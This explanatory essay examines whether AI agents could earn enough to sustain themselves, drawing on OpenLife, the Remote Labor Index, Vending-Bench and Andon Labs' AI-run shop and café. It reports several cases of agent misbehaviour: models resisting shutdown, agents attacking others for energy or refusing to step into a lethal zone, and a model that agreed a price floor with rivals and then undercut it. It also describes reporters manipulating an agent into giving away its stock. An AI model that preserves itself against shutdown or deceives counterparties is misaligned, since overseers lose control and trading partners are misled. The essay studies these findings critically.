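Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define such an agent as a persistent AI system that can sustain its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, without people having to take part. Over a period such as a week, its expected revenue must at least equal its costs:

$\text{expected revenue} \ge \text{inference} + \text{tools} + \text{cloud} + \text{transaction fees} + \text{retries}$

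Inference means running the language model, cloud costs are for rented servers and storage, and retries are attempts the agent repeats after a failure.

Suppose an agent attempts ten jobs a week at $200 each and clients accept three of them. Its weekly revenue is then $600.

| Cost | Assumed amount per week |
|---|---|
| Inference, at $30 a job | $300 |
| Tools | $40 |
| Cloud | $50 |
| Transactions, at 10% of revenue | $60 |
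| Retries | $90 |
| Total | $540 |

The agent makes a profit of $60. If clients accepted only two jobs, it would lose $120. Each accepted job brings in $180 after the fee, and the other costs come to $480, so the agent breaks even if clients accept about 27% of its work. If inference cost $60 a job, they would have to accept about 43% for it to break even.

The agent also needs savings. Even if clients accept 30% of its work on average, they will accept two jobs or fewer in about 38% of weeks. The agent could run out of money during a bad month, just as a robot that collects enough energy on average can get stranded far from its charger.

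Using a more capable model doesn't necessarily help. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, simulated five language-model agents that earned energy by answering multiple-choice questions and spent it on every token, or piece of text, they generated. The cost was

$C = 0.015 \, T \sqrt{S}$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $S$ the size of the model. Generating 10,000 tokens cost a model of size 4 300 units and a model of size 9 450 units, while a correct answer to a question of medium difficulty earned 500. The two larger models spent more than they earned, even when the researchers charged every model the same price per token. All five models were small by current standards, so the result may not apply to the best ones.

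Qu and colleagues think self-funding agents could appear soon, but they admit there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long in realistic conditions. Small errors accumulate over long tasks, and agents that change their own strategies can get worse at things they used to do well. They also point out that no comprehensive test measured both what an agent earns and what it costs to run.

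### Six agents on an allowance

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tried this on the open internet. They ran six language-model agents for about twelve weeks, until mid-June 2026, and told none of them what work to do. Two used a Claude model, two Gemini, one GPT and one a smaller model that ran locally. Each had long-term memory, tools and access to online services. Every call to a language model reduced the agent's budget, and an agent that used up its budget counted as dead.

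The agents received no numerical reward. A background process sorted their recent activity into actions and outcomes, and a language model assessed these in words. Another process added recurring lessons to a policy file, which the agent read whenever it became active and could follow or ignore. Masumori and colleagues thought that reducing the assessments to one number would bring back the fixed objective they wanted to avoid. But because a language model made the assessments, the standards behind them probably came largely from its training.

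The first agent initially woke every five minutes, and each waking cost a few cents. At an assumed 3 cents, 288 wakings a day would cost about $8.60 before the agent had done anything useful. On some nights it spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent named itself sami and rewrote its self-description file as a message to the next self that would wake up.

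The starting balance was $600, and it ran out before any agent earned enough to keep going. Mass posting attracted little response, and platforms blocked some of the agents' attempts to make money. From 9 May the researchers paid a basic income of $15 a day. Around day 79, one agent, sami, published a short book of its essays, and on day 85 a stranger bought a copy for $5. This was the first income any agent had earned outside a task set by the researchers.

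Running out of money was fatal, therefore, only if the researchers enforced the rule, and when it mattered they chose not to. Even a "dead" agent's files could have stayed on a disk until somebody added funds, so the agent was more like a vacuum cleaner with a flat battery than a starving animal.

The agents did become more active on their own. Masumori and colleagues counted a message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes, and the share of spontaneous messages rose steeply from late April, when the researchers changed the agents' instructions. The original instructions described each agent as a personal assistant with no independent goals and prohibited it from pursuing self-preservation or acquiring resources. The researchers removed this and told the agents that they were artificial life, living in the real world. They acknowledge that they can't separate the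 effect of the new wording from anything that emerged by itself.

People also helped throughout by creating accounts, repairing failures and adding features, often at an agent's request. The researchers didn't describe the experiment in the agents' prompts, but they didn't hide it, and several agents found out about it and discussed it. An agent may write about survival because it knows it is in a study of artificial life.

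These confounds make the agents' apparent concern with survival hard to interpret, but they don't explain away the failure to earn a living. The agents failed even though they had help and their instructions no longer discouraged them from acquiring money.

Masumori and colleagues give two reasons for this failure. First, the internet is built for people, so an agent can't easily get past phone verification or obtain an identity by itself. Second, a language model can competently solve a problem somebody gives it, but is much weaker at finding and solving the problems it must solve to survive. They didn't measure this difference, but it fits what the agents did. One agent showed plenty of initiative by composing more than a thousand pieces of music, but this didn't cover the agent's running costs. Masumori and colleagues suggest adding a separate layer that sets goals and passes them on as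 concrete tasks.

### When somebody else has found the job

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on paid work that somebody has already found and described. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed, such as floor plans, animated advertisements and reports. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least as good as the freelancer's.

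The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a best result of 15.8% in July 2026. Welingelichte Kringen's Dutch article *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led the ranking on 10 November 2026 with 41.3%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%.

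These rates allow a rough estimate of whether an agent could cover its costs. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the projects were worth $632.60 on average. If a model does equally well on cheap and expensive projects, its expected pay per project is the success rate times that average:

- October 2025: $0.025 \times 632.60 \approx 16$ dollars, when the testers let an agent spend up to $30 on each project
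- July 2026: $0.158 \times 632.60 \approx 100$ dollars, when the limit for the leading model was $150
- November 2026: $0.413 \times 632.60 \approx 261$ dollars

So if the November leader also had a limit of $150, it would have earned more than it spent generating the work. The assumption about expensive projects may be roughly right, since the Center for AI Safety found that success rates didn't fall on projects that had taken humans longer. But half of the projects were worth $200 or less, and at $200 each the November leader would earn only about $83 per project on average, so its profit would depend heavily on which jobs it got.

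The estimate also leaves out the work of getting those jobs. The index gives the agent a brief and all the necessary files, and it excludes projects that require direct contact with a client. A freelancer has to know when the work is good enough to send. An automated judge that the Center for AI Safety built from a leading AI agent accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted about 6%. If an agent used such a judge to forecast its income, the forecast would include nearly three times as many paid jobs as clients would accept.

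Better models make agents more able to do paid work, but they may also lower the prices agents can charge, because a client who can use the same model has less reason to hire an agent that runs on it. 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article on freelance platforms, reports that Upwork has acknowledged that AI is reducing demand for contracts worth $500 or less. In early 2026 the number of contracts on Upwork for generative AI and creative production was 90% higher than a year before, but average income per contract had fallen by 13%.

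### Simulated profits and real customers

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test, created by the company Andon Labs, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a simulated year. The agent has to order stock, set prices, negotiate with suppliers who may try to exploit it, and pay daily fees. The score is the average of five runs.

In a simulated competition in August 2026, three models ran rival vending machines and could email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and then undercut it.

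But real customers, unlike simulated ones, don't buy according to rules in a program, and they may ignore the business or take advantage of it. In Anthropic's Project Vend, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office in 2025 and lost money, partly by selling things below cost. Anthropic reported better results from a second phase with newer models, but Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) mentions an AI-run vending machine, also set up with Andon Labs, that went bankrupt after *Wall Street Journal* reporters manipulated the agent into giving away all its stock.

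Andon Labs has since let agents manage larger businesses. In April 2026 it gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and told it to make a shop in San Francisco profitable. Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and manages three human employees. It charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25, and it approved every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop.

Reports of the losses differ. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* says the shop was down $62,000 after four months. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) says that just over $60,000 of the $100,000 was left after five months, with about $20,000 in revenue and about $20,000 in costs for the AI model alone. The second account can't include all the costs. Its figures imply total spending of about $60,000, but the model and five months' rent at $7,500 a month would have cost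 about $57,500, leaving only about $2,500 for stock and wages. Either the loss was larger or Andon Labs paid some of the bills separately.

Another agent, Mona, has managed a café in Stockholm since mid-April. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that within about a month Mona had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and made $5,700 in sales. It obtained a permit for outdoor seating and advertised for staff, but also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves. ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*, an Israeli news report, says that Mona spent about $38,000 in total under its first model and took in $9,000 in revenue. That spending exceeds the original budget and the revenue combined, so somebody must have added money.

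Andon Labs then switched Mona to a different model, which ordered less. But Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café takes in, so it would make no profit on those days even if the coffee, premises and staff were free.

Andon Labs' shop and café had no human-run equivalents to compare them with, and many new shops and cafés lose money under human managers too, so the results don't show that an agent couldn't run one successfully. But so far the large profits have come from simulations, and the agents running these two businesses have needed people to cover their losses.

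### Are the agents trying to survive?

An agent with a strong drive to survive would presumably try hard to avoid running out of money. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, looked for such a drive in agents on a simulated 30-by-30 grid. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and gained 50 by landing on a food source. The prompt included these rules and the fact that an agent would die if its energy fell below zero, but no instruction to survive.

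In one experiment, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Each could share energy with the other or kill it and take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3% of trials.

The researchers then added one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. Masumori and Ikegami don't say how many trials they ran, but the percentages and standard deviations fit six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the sentence and in one of six with it. If the sentence had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about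 8% of the time.

In another experiment, agents had instructions to collect a treasure to the north within 20 steps. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always complied when the path was safe, but they complied in only 33.3% of trials when they had to cross a poison zone that, according to the prompt, would soon kill them if they stepped on it. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time in both conditions.

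Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks and refusals as signs of a survival instinct. If so, the instinct is far from universal, since some models walked into the poison whenever told to. In a different simulation in May 2026, agents also had to earn energy to stay alive. Fortune (2026) describes a world with ten agents, each with more than 120 tools. According to Euronews (2026), the agents running on GPT-5 Mini committed only two crimes but did too little to survive, and all died within seven days.

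The agents might also have protected themselves in order to complete their task, since a dead agent can't collect treasure. This explanation fits the poison experiment well. The agents that entered the zone got about 7 squares north on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path, so they may have died before reaching the treasure. An agent that expected this would have had no reason to go in even if it cared only about the task. The explanation fits the attacks less well, because those agents had no task.

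Masumori and Ikegami suggest that such behaviour could be imitation. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people struggling to stay alive, so a model may continue a story about starvation as a person would. The effect of the sentence about a game supports this reading, because the sentence changed the kind of story but not the rules or the amount of energy. So does one agent's message to its victim, "No hard feelings", which sounds like a line from a film. But an agent that reliably acts to preserve itself poses the same problem for people who want to switch it off, even if it learned to do so from stories.

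The instructions can also be ambiguous. Telling an agent that it will die without energy, and giving it nothing to do except look for energy, may seem to imply that it should stay alive. Hansen and colleagues' simulation shows how much the stated goal matters. They told every agent that survival was its primary motivation, but also gave some the goal of maximising the group's total energy. These agents gave energy to others that had run out, sometimes so much that they themselves shut down.

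Researchers have raised the same questions about tests in which language models learn that they are about to be switched off. Chin (2026) reviews several in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*. Some models interfered with the shutdown, in situations researchers had designed to provoke this. Clearer instructions reduced the interference, so ambiguity probably explained part of it, but some models continued to resist. Chin attributes this to the pursuit of goals rather than a wish to live.

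His explanation doesn't easily account for one finding he reports, that models resisted shutdown more when told they would never run again. Whether the shutdown is permanent makes no difference to the task, but it would matter to an agent that valued its survival as an end and not only as a means. Permanence would also make the scene more dramatic for a model imitating stories. To tell these two explanations apart, researchers could describe the same permanent shutdown in dry technical language and see whether the resistance disappeared.

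None of these experiments is good evidence that language models value their own survival for its own sake. The OpenLife agents wrote a great deal about staying alive but were poor at doing what it required. This doesn't rule out a drive to survive, since people who want something badly can also be poor at getting it, but it shows that what an agent writes about survival is a poor guide to how well it will look after itself.

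### What money wouldn't secure

An agent that earned more than it cost would still depend on data centre staff to replace failed disks, on power companies, and on the few factories that can make advanced chips. Even a largely self-sufficient factory would have to import those chips. Five of the six OpenLife agents also depended on a company that owned their language model and could change it or stop selling access. The sixth used a model that ran on local hardware, which people still had to supply.

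With money, the agent could switch between hosting companies, but it couldn't buy the legal identity they may require. Qu and colleagues note that legal systems don't currently recognise AI software as an independent legal actor, and usually hold its developers or operators responsible for what it does. An agent's contracts and savings therefore legally belong to someone else, who can normally cancel the contracts and take the money.

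The founders of Andon Labs hold the lease on Luna's shop. In Sweden, signing a contract or applying to the authorities usually requires BankID, an electronic ID tied to a person's identity number, and Mona couldn't get one.

Lawmakers could change this. Qu and colleagues discuss a limited legal status, somewhat like a company's, under which an agent could hold assets, carry insurance and be sued. They worry that full legal personhood would let people avoid responsibility for harmful agents they had released. Even the limited status would make an agent more secure, because its owner could no longer empty its account, though a court could still freeze its funds.

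So an agent that pays its way still depends on others to keep it running, though they have a better reason to do so. Under premise 5, this could make its autonomy last longer, but it wouldn't make the agent self-governing. An ordinary vending machine can earn more than it costs without governing itself, and Qu and colleagues assume that even their self-funding agents would pursue goals set by a developer.
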